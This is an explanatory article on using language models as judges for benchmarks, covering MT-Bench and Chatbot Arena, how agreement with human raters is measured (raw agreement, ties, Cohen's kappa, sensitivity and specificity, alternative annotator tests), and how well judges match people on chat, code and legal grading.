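# Can AI models be trusted to grade AI output? Agreement with human judgment and the limits of model-graded benchmarks

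## What it means for one model to grade another

A benchmark for language models is a set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. For years the rule was mostly mechanical, with a program checking a multiple-choice letter against a key or running the model's code on test cases. Many newer benchmarks use a second language model, called the judge, to do the scoring. The judge reads a prompt and an answer (or two competing answers) and returns a verdict, which may be a winner, a tie, a score, or correct or incorrect. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and a benchmark scored this way is model-graded. Developers use the scores to choose between models and to decide whether a change in training helped, so a bad judge can lead them to pick the worse model or keep a change that didn't help.

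### Why judges replaced word counts and much human rating

Automatic scoring of free text used to rely on metrics such as BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, which measure how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, describe such metrics as needing little computation but performing poorly on open-ended tasks. MT-Bench, an early model-graded benchmark, includes one such task, a request for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Two excellent posts might share almost no phrasing, and a dull one that named the same beaches as the reference could outscore them both.

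People can tell the dull post from the good ones, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their labellers, mostly graduate students, 20 dollars to judge 20 questions. At that rate, one vote on every pairing of six models (15 pairs, 80 questions) comes to 1,200 dollars, and a seventh model adds 480. A research group can pay that once, but paying it and waiting for the votes after every training run is much harder. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, note that the limits of human rating matter most where evaluation has to run continuously, during training or across a large public leaderboard. A model judge can make the same 1,200 comparisons much faster, and it writes out a reason for each.

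### One item from prompt to score

An example from Zheng and colleagues compares answers from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The first question is an exam question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both models answer that the money supply increases. The follow-up question is how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples. LLaMA's three examples are all versions of "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

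A script now pastes the question and both answers into a judge prompt. In their default template, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge must write a short explanation, then end with A, B or C in double square brackets, where C means a tie. For two-turn items like this one, they chose to show both full conversations in a single prompt, because GPT-4 could fail to identify which earlier answer a follow-up referred to when they split the turns into separate prompts.

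GPT-4, the judge here, criticized LLaMA's repetition, praised Vicuna's examples and favoured Vicuna. When this step is automated, a script searches the judge's text for the code that gives the verdict and discards the rest. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B itself as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were unusable, depending on the template, because it tended to state its preference in ordinary sentences without the code.

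A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the script then runs the comparison again with the two answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues adopted a cautious rule in which an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and differing verdicts count as a tie.

What remains is arithmetic. A win counts 1, a tie one half and a loss 0, and the average over all items is the win rate. A model with 44 wins, 16 ties and 20 losses over 80 questions has a win rate of 65%. With many models, benchmark builders often fit a Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each model $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

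$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

and chooses the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. A model that should beat another 65% of the time sits about 0.62 above it on this scale. If the judge has scored answers one at a time, there is less to do. The MT-Bench leaderboard score is the plain average of 160 scores from 1 to 10, one for each turn of 80 two-turn questions. In 2023 GPT-4 averaged 8.99 and LLaMA-13B 2.61.

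### Verdict formats and their costs

The bond question used pairwise comparison, where the judge only has to decide which answer is better. Small differences are easier to see side by side, and nobody has to define what a score of 7 means. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, which required 173,250 verdicts from each judge. Comparing every model with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor, takes about 16,500. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use an anchor, so their rankings depend partly on which one is chosen. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether either answer was good.

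Single-answer grading needs one verdict per answer, so a new model can join a leaderboard without being compared with the others. It suits tasks where an answer's absolute quality matters, such as marking students' mathematics for partial credit, the task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026). But two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The two formats are also not interchangeable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly.

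The evidence is mixed on whether comparing answers or scoring them individually produces better rankings, although the usual advice favours comparison. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys recovered the order of answers at different quality levels almost perfectly by comparing pairs, but barely at all with rubric scores. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared pairs. In *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), judges ranked 63 models, and all the judges except GPT-4o did worse when they compared answers than when they scored each one. The two results may not conflict, because the judges in *JuStRank* compared each answer only with one from a fixed anchor, not with answers from the other ranked models. When the anchor beats nearly every model on a prompt, these comparisons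 give little information about how the losing models rank against each other.

Either format can include a reference answer, which is a known good answer the judge can use for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. But someone has to supply the reference. Zheng and colleagues had the judge write its own before it saw the answers it would grade, so the method depends on how well the judge can solve the problem. Some tasks also have no sensible reference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) had to exclude one of its datasets from the reference-based tests because it lacked suitable reference answers.

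A rubric breaks the verdict into written criteria. In the design tested in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), the judge rules on each criterion separately, and the system then combines the rulings into a score or a preference. A reader can see where an answer lost points, which matters in law, where graders have a duty to give reasons. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that rubrics have also become popular for training models in fields where no program can check the answer. However, a judge that keeps to the rubric can miss a fundamental error that its writers didn't think to include.

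In all these formats, the judge usually decides from the text it is given. Some newer judges, covered in a survey by You et al., run code, open files or retrieve documents before they rule. This helps when the text alone cannot show whether, for example, an AI agent changed the database record it reports changing.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Two projects from 2023 set the pattern for much of this. They came from LMSYS, a research collaboration that included UC Berkeley, Stanford and other universities. Both projects began because users strongly preferred the new chat models to the base models they were built on, yet standard exams showed little difference between them. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95.

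Chatbot Arena, which came first, is a website where visitors type any prompt and get answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. They can keep chatting before they vote for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that reputation doesn't influence it. *Chatbot Arena*, the launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), reported 4,700 votes on nine open models after the first week. In *Chatbot Arena*, a fuller paper on the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one scoring scale. They also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company name.

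The leaderboard first used Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Elo results depend on the order of the votes, and the team later switched to the Bradley-Terry model. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. The site is now called Arena.

MT-Bench was the controlled counterpart to Chatbot Arena. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*, the team identified eight kinds of request in two months of Arena prompts: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. They wrote ten questions by hand for each. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. For example, after writing a post about Hawaii, the model must rewrite it so that every sentence starts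 with the letter A.

MT-Bench was both a leaderboard test and an experiment on judges. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on its questions from 58 expert-level labellers, took another 3,000 from the Arena, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs of answers. Much of the later confidence in model judges comes from that comparison.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

Both projects judged answers by what people liked, which is reasonable to measure but easy to mistake for accuracy. For example, Vicuna's answer about the bonds said that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. This is backwards, because such purchases push bond prices up and interest rates down. GPT-4 nonetheless called the answer "relevant and accurate". Its choice of Vicuna is hard to fault as a judgment of which answer a person would prefer, since LLaMA's reply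 was nearly useless, but it missed the error in the economics.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should first ask whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only when the answers are level on both. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but should lose to "Barcelona", which at least attempts the question. "Barcelona" should in turn lose to "Madrid", even if the wrong answer is better phrased. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd voters drift from this order as questions get harder. Voters who cannot check a proof or code in the time available tend to reward the answer that looks more plausible, or is merely longer.

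A judge may agree with voters and still be a poor guide to correctness, so the human labels used to test it have to match the purpose. Votes are about as good a standard as exists for a travel post, but the label for a mathematical proof should come from someone who has checked it. The default MT-Bench prompt mixes correctness with preference, because it lists accuracy alongside creativity and depth and the judge returns a single verdict. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

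### Grading answers and ranking models

A judge can also be good at grading answers and bad at ranking the models that wrote them. Gera and colleagues stress that how a judge's errors are distributed across models matters as well as how many it makes. Suppose model X answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and model Y answers 60. A judge that gets one verdict in five wrong, at random, will on average credit X with about 57 correct answers and Y with 56. The gap shrinks, and with so few questions chance could reverse it, but the judge favors neither model. A second judge makes only four mistakes in 200 verdicts, all of them wrong answers from Y that it marks as correct. It is right 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the first judge, but it credits Y with 64 correct answers and X with 62, which puts the weaker model first.

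A model-graded benchmark can be trusted to rank models if the judge's errors, measured against the standard that fits the task, are small enough and evenly enough spread that the model with the higher score is actually better. Whether that holds depends a good deal on how far apart the models are in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on judges for search systems, points out that a ranking looks more accurate when the test includes many systems of very different quality, because the easy comparisons raise the average. Practitioners more often choose between a few strong systems, or between two versions of the same one, and the paper leaves open whether judges can reliably detect differences that small.

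## How agreement between a judge and humans is measured

In the headline result of Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench experiment, which excludes ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, those rates were 66% and 63%.

### What happens to the ties

These percentages are raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Some of the difference between 66% and 85% comes from the change in baseline, because two graders guessing at random will match a third of the time with three possible verdicts and half the time with two. The tie-free figure also covers fewer votes, 859 out of 1,343. The published counts imply that in the other 484 votes, where GPT-4, the expert or both called a tie, the two agreed only about a third of the time. So GPT-4 usually picked the same winner as the experts when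 both chose one, but it was poor at predicting when the experts would call a tie.

A tie meant different things for the human graders and GPT-4. People were instructed on the labelling page to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4's ties included every comparison where swapping the order of the answers had changed its verdict.

Excluding ties can make a weak judge look strong. With ties included, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, matched the experts on 54% of votes, compared with 66% for GPT-4. With ties excluded, both scored 85%. Claude-v1 changed its verdict with the order of the answers far more often than GPT-4 did. Each such change counted as a tie, so excluding ties left only 648 of Claude-v1's 1,341 votes.

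A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues define human agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same vote on a random question. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people and scores 2/3. GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts, compared with 81% among the experts themselves, therefore suggests that its votes were more typical than an average expert's, but doesn't show that they were more accurate.

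### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both graders picked A, B or tie at their usual rates but ignored the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with these invented results:

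| | Judge says A | Judge says B | Judge says tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person says A** | 32 | 5 | 1 | 38 |
| **Person says B** | 5 | 32 | 1 | 38 |
| **Person says tie** | 11 | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| **Total** | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 32 + 32 + 2 = 66 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.66. Chance agreement is the product of their rates for each verdict, summed over the verdicts. That is 0.38 × 0.48 for A, the same for B, and 0.24 × 0.04 for ties, or about 0.37 in total. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.46.

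Without the 24 pairs that the person called a tie, the judge matches 64 of the remaining 76, or 84%. Without the judge's two remaining ties as well, the figure is 64 of 74, or 86%. Kappa on those 74 pairs is 0.73, because only two verdicts are left and chance agreement is one half. A truthful report on this judge could therefore give its agreement as 86%, 84% or 66%, and its kappa as 0.73 or 0.46. Most of that variation comes from how ties are treated, which is easy to leave out of a summary.

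### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

A much larger measurement from 2026 seems to have run into this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from models released in 2024 to ones released in March 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three datasets:

- 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, with expert votes
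- 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where the label records which answer is objectively correct
- 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one

The agreement figures use one verdict per item from each judge. The team did further runs to check whether the judges repeated their verdicts and whether the order of the answers affected them. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 and suppressed the built-in reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer, although two Gemini Pro models could still use up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for it. The judges might do better with their reasoning switched on.

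On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues call the gap between the two measures "kappa deflation". It averaged 39 points, and they attribute it to chance agreement. They argue that a judge would match a third of the labels by luck, because MT-Bench has three possible verdicts in roughly equal numbers.

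The formula doesn't support this. With raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of 1/3, kappa is 0.52 / 0.67, or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 at the same raw agreement would require chance agreement of about 0.71. But if the human labels are split evenly among three verdicts, chance agreement is exactly 1/3, however the judge's own verdicts are distributed.

Ties are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. The paper's raw agreement figures, including the full results in its appendix, exclude every item that humans called a tie. The paper doesn't state whether kappa excludes them too, but a chance level of one third makes sense only if a tie is one of three verdicts, and the appendix lists the MT-Bench format as A, B or tie. If kappa covers all items, a value of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, since (0.65 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.48. On this reading, including ties lowers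 agreement by about 20 points, and the correction for chance accounts for the remaining 17.

RewardBench offers a check because its labels contain no ties. Norman and colleagues placed the preferred answer in either position at random, so chance agreement should be about one half. Claude Opus 4.6 had raw agreement of 94.3%, which implies a kappa of 0.886, and the paper reports 0.879. Chance therefore explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on RewardBench, which has no ties to drop, but only a small part of it on MT-Bench. Three equally common labels give a chance level of one third, compared with one half for two, so balanced labels lower chance agreement on MT-Bench. The paper suggests instead that they raise it, and that this is why the gap is largest there.

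Kappa is still worth reporting, and the paper is right that 85% agreement alone is not enough. But its result doesn't show that 37 points of a judge's agreement are luck. If the reading above is correct, the result mostly repeats what the 2023 figures had already shown, that judges and people often disagree about when two answers are equally good.

The 2026 judges also seem to match the MT-Bench experts about as well as GPT-4 did three years earlier. The comparison is rough because Norman and colleagues count a judge's tie as an error when the human picked a winner, while Zheng and colleagues leave such votes out. There was also little room to improve, since the experts' majority vote matched individual experts on only 90% of the tie-free votes, and no judge could have scored higher on the same votes.

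### When almost all the answers are good

Raw agreement is also a weak measure when one verdict is much more common than the other, as is normal when strong models answer questions they mostly get right.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured the effect on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking the acceptable one. About 20 crowd workers had picked the more natural sentence in each of 348 pairs. In 19 pairs, at most half of the workers agreed with the benchmark's label, so those labels are suspect. Tang and Qu then had three language models make the same choices to test whether models could replace people in checking the labels.

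The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, compared with 87% for a single person and 93% for a panel of five. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the suspect labels, while a single person caught 47%. Raw agreement barely reflects this failure, because a checker that approved every label would agree with the majority on nearly 95% of the pairs.

There were only 19 suspect labels, and Tang and Qu's preplanned comparison of the best model with a three-person panel was inconclusive. On a Quebec French benchmark with 112 suspect labels, the gap was much smaller: the same three models caught 38% to 46%, and one person caught 50%. The models were checking benchmark labels rather than grading AI answers, but the arithmetic is the same for any judge that grades mostly good answers.

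Kappa does fall in response to this kind of failure, sometimes sharply. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) asked models to write data-analysis code and explain it, then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each explanation described the code accurately. One author also labelled 105 of the responses by hand. The judge called all 105 explanations accurate and she found three inaccurate, so they agreed on 102, but kappa was 0. When a grader always gives the same verdict, its chance agreement equals its raw agreement, so the numerator of the kappa formula is zero.

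A kappa of 0 depends heavily on the sample as well as on the judge. Zhang and Coston also collected 45 responses chosen to include unusual and difficult cases. The judge agreed with the author on 43 of them, a slightly lower rate than in the earlier sample, but kappa was 0.65.

The same effect is extreme in RewardBench. Its standard loading script puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. Norman and colleagues point out that every judge then gets a kappa of exactly 0, however often it picks the right answer. When they randomized the positions, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

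### Sensitivity and specificity

For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the remedy is to report the judge's two error rates separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct answers marked correct}}{\text{all correct answers}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{incorrect answers marked incorrect}}{\text{all incorrect answers}}$$

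The judge in Zhang and Coston's sample had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. These figures show that it labeled every item positive more clearly than either 97% agreement or a kappa of 0 does. If suspect labels count as the incorrect items, the models in the grammar study had a specificity of 9% to 20% on the English pairs.

Unlike kappa, sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of answers that are correct. If half the answers in a test set are correct, a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each agrees with the true labels 90% of the time and has a kappa of 0.80. If 95% are correct, the judge still agrees 90% of the time, but its kappa falls to 0.43. Sensitivity and specificity can change if a new set has harder answers or subtler mistakes, but that change reflects a real decline in the judge's performance.

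Separate rates also show a trade-off that a single number hides. When Tang and Qu asked the models to rate each sentence on its own from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between the two, the models caught 38% to 52% of the suspect English labels. But across the English and French sets, they also flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs whose labels at least three quarters of the people supported. For someone cleaning a benchmark, whether rating is an improvement over choosing depends on whether it is worse to leave a bad item in the test or to throw out a good one.

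Specificity can only be measured on incorrect answers, and a random sample of a strong model's output may contain very few. A judge that catches half of all inaccurate explanations would still miss all three of Zhang and Coston's cases one time in eight, so three cases are too few to distinguish a useless judge from a mediocre one. Researchers can deliberately collect more incorrect answers. Raw agreement and kappa on the enriched set then no longer represent normal use, but specificity remains meaningful as long as the added mistakes resemble those in the output the judge will grade.

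Pairwise comparisons have no direct equivalent, because A and B are only positions. The best substitute is to publish the whole table of verdicts, like the one above, so readers can see how the two graders used ties and recompute whichever figure they prefer.

### Agreement between judges

Checking a judge against other judges avoids the expense of human labels, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation, even when the models come from three competing companies.

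In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified the student's mistake in each of 100 excerpts. The options included a calculation slip, the wrong choice of operation, a gap in understanding, and a label for excerpts that didn't contain enough information to tell. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts independently, then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

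Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between any two of the three models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the settled human labels. A majority vote of the models had a kappa of 0.57 with the human labels, lower than the best single model's 0.60.

A vote among models cancels errors only if the models make different ones, and these models all tended to diagnose gaps in understanding. In one excerpt, the student correctly worked through two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The human label was "not enough information", but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The models used the "not enough information" label for 9% to 10% of the excerpts, compared with 21% in the human labels.

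The human labels are uncertain too. Before their discussion, the two researchers disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, and their kappa was 0.59, about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels. The models' low figures therefore partly reflect a task that people also find hard, and the team had deliberately chosen many excerpts of kinds that were difficult to tell apart. But random human error alone would not lead three models to the same wrong diagnosis. That shared tendency is stronger evidence than the low figures that the models' agreement with each other overstated their accuracy.

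A similar pattern appeared in 2023. On first-turn MT-Bench votes, excluding ties, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other 94% of the time, but each agreed with the human experts only 85% of the time. The pattern disappears when ties are included (63% between the models, 66% between GPT-4 and the experts), because Claude often changed its verdict.

A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly even though it strongly favoured answers in one position. High self-agreement shows only that a judge repeats its verdicts, including the mistaken ones, though low self-agreement is still a reason to distrust it.

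### Testing whether a judge could replace a person

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. By convention, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial", but the same judge's kappa can move from one band to the other when the mix of answers changes. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a more concrete standard: the judge should do about as well as the people it would replace. For their test, the judge and at least three people must label the same sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.

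The test sets aside one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people. Suppose the judge votes A on the earlier question, where three people voted A, A and B. If the person who voted B is set aside, the remaining votes are both A. The judge matches both and the person set aside matches neither, so the judge wins this item. If one of the A voters is set aside instead, the remaining votes are A and B. The judge and that voter each match one, so the item counts in favour of both.

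Over all the items, this gives two proportions for each person $j$. One, $\rho_j^f$, is the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person. The other, $\rho_j^h$, is the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. A statistical test then asks whether the data support

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if the inequality holds for at least half of the people. So a judge can pass against experts even if it is somewhat worse than they are, by a margin that the researcher chose.

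They tried six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But on MT-Bench, none passed in the main experiment. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the items, and the experts matched each other on 66%, yet GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts under the test, even with the margin of 0.2.

This seems to contradict the 2023 claim that GPT-4 agreed with experts as well as they agreed with each other. The results differ partly because the 2023 comparison compared two averages, while the test requires positive evidence in the judge's favor, and the MT-Bench sample provided little evidence either way. Each item had votes from about two experts on average, so setting one expert aside often left only one vote to compare against. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge is unlikely to pass when the people disagree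 a lot. A failure may therefore mean that the judge is worse than the experts, or that the labels are too few and too noisy to tell.

The test also requires the same group of people to label all the items, which rarely happens when hundreds of crowd workers each label a handful. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, drops this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items and draws a panel of at least three human labels for each. It then computes the panel's agreement twice, once with only human labels and once with the judge's label replacing one of them, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two graders. The judge passes if the swap raises the panel's disagreement by no more than a set proportion, 10% by default for panels of three. For instance, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.5, the mixed panel's alpha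 must be at least 0.45, and the data must support this with 95% confidence.

Across 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 95, but it also gave every judge several attempts. Around 100 items were often enough for a result. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any agreement among the humans for the judge to preserve.

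Both tests are better than checking whether kappa exceeds some threshold, but they still evaluate labels rather than rankings. They pool the answers from all models, so the judge in the earlier example, whose few mistakes all favoured the weaker model, would probably pass either test easily.

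## How closely judges match human preferences across tasks

GPT-4's 85% agreement with the MT-Bench experts is an average over 15 pairs of models. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement for each pair separately, again without ties, it rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those furthest apart.

### Why closely matched models are harder to judge

Comparisons between unequal models raise a judge's average agreement with people because they take little skill to get right. If people prefer GPT-4's answers to LLaMA-13B's 95% of the time, a judge that always picked GPT-4 without reading either answer would match 95% of their votes. If people split 52 to 48 between two models, always picking the preferred one would match only 52%.

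When judges choose between strong models, their agreement with people is at the 70% end of the range. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 55 of 100 prompts, and a judge disagrees with them on 30 of the 100. If the disagreements fall at random, the judge will on average put X ahead by only 52 to 48. This shrinks X's lead from 10 points to 4, so a benchmark needs about six times as many prompts to detect it with the same confidence. If the judge instead switches 18 prompts from X to Y and 12 from Y to X, it will put Y ahead by 51 to 49.

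People probably disagree more about close pairs too, which limits how well any judge could do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Professionals compared a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with one that a human expert made for the same task. Two professionals agreed most often when the model was weak, and OpenAI's automated grader also agreed with them most often on those models.

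### Chat, office work and code

For general chat, the main evidence beyond MT-Bench is a sample of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes that Zheng and colleagues compared with GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. Only the person who typed each prompt voted on the answers, so there is no human agreement rate to compare these figures with. The nine models ranged from LLaMA-13B and Dolly-12B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons must have been easy.

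OpenAI's grader for GDPval had a harder job. It is a version of GPT-5 that opens the files and compares them as a professional would, and it agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two professionals. GPT-4 also scored 66% on MT-Bench with ties included, but the two numbers are not equivalent. Patwardhan and colleagues record a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as

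$$1 - |H - A|$$

where $H$ is the human's verdict and $A$ the grader's. A tie therefore gets half credit against a win or a loss, and a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. On MT-Bench, where the verdicts had to match exactly, guessing scores 33%.

An automated grader would save time, since each human comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI still recommends human experts, and it excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading, partly because the grader has no internet access and can run only Python. The grader also agreed less with human experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which may reflect self-preference.

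Code looks like a task on which people and judges should agree, because it either runs or doesn't. But developers choosing between two suggestions care about more than that. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on about 500 real choices in each of three settings:

- completions that appear while a developer types
- edits that a developer requests for a highlighted piece of code
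- answers to coding questions in Chatbot Arena

The judges saw every pair in both orders. Among pairs where it gave the same verdict both times, the best judge agreed with the developer on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

As with Claude-v1 on MT-Bench, leaving out the pairs where the order changed the verdict makes some judges look more accurate than they are. The paper also gives an overall accuracy, which is as low as 19% for one judge. A score that low on a two-way choice is only possible if a changed verdict counts as an error. If so, the leader on chat answers, a specialised judge called Atla Selene 1, gave a usable verdict on only about 36% of the pairs. GPT-5 mini matched developers almost as often (66%) and gave a usable verdict on about 88%.

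Mittal and colleagues tested how well people could predict the original developer's choice by comparing it with the majority view of a group of annotators. The majority agreed with the developer on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. These baselines come from only 30 examples, so each could easily be off by 15 points. The evidence for a gap between judges and people is therefore fairly weak, except perhaps for completions. There is better evidence that developers' choices are hard for anyone to predict. The two completions in a typical pair differ by only about five lines, and the developer may choose between them for reasons not shown in the file, such as team conventions.

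The paper is more informative about why judges and developers differ. Its method, TRACE, has a language model describe how paired answers differ, then merges these descriptions with criteria from human annotators into one list. A model marks which answer in each pair does better on each criterion. Mittal and colleagues then fit one statistical model to predict the developers' choices from these marks, and a separate one for each judge. If a criterion has a larger weight for the judges than for the developers, it counts more in the judges' choices.

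Judges and developers gave clearly different weights to eight criteria. For completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code was logically complete and too little to whether it was explicit and easy to read. In one example, the task was to write a function that works on a list of stock prices. The developer chose the version that wrote out the starting case, while five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict preferred the more compact one. Judges also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they preferred long explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones and answers that used details of their particular problem. A language model marked the criteria for this analysis, so errors in its marks could distort the weights.

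### Law, business and health

Experts often disagree on how to grade long professional answers, which makes it harder to say what a judge should match. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams in German law. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Nagl and colleagues chose three solutions to each of 15 legal case problems: one written by a person without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers marked each solution out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. GPT-5.4-mini then marked the solutions with the same ten-part rubric. Its marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and the kappa for agreement on whether a solution should pass was 0.60.

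The judge's mark was 11 points from the reviewers' average on a typical solution, while the reviewers' own highest and lowest marks were 24 points apart on average. If the reviewers' marks are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer's mark would typically be about 13 points from the average of the other three. By this rough estimate, the judge was as close to the group as another lawyer would have been.

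Agreement was worse on model-written solutions, where the correlation fell to 0.64. In the alternative annotator test, the judge did well enough to replace 60% of the reviewers on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on model-written solutions. A benchmark for models contains only model-written answers, so a judge validated on human work may do worse in actual use.

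The paper doesn't establish why this happens. One possibility is that models write in the correct exam style even when they get the law wrong. Nagl and colleagues found many solutions, mostly from open-weight models, that were well structured but argued from the wrong legal rules. A judge that relied too much on structure would overrate them. The samples are also very small, with 15 model-written solutions and five reviewers. Changing one reviewer's result therefore moves the test score by 20 points, and the confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 15% to 95%.

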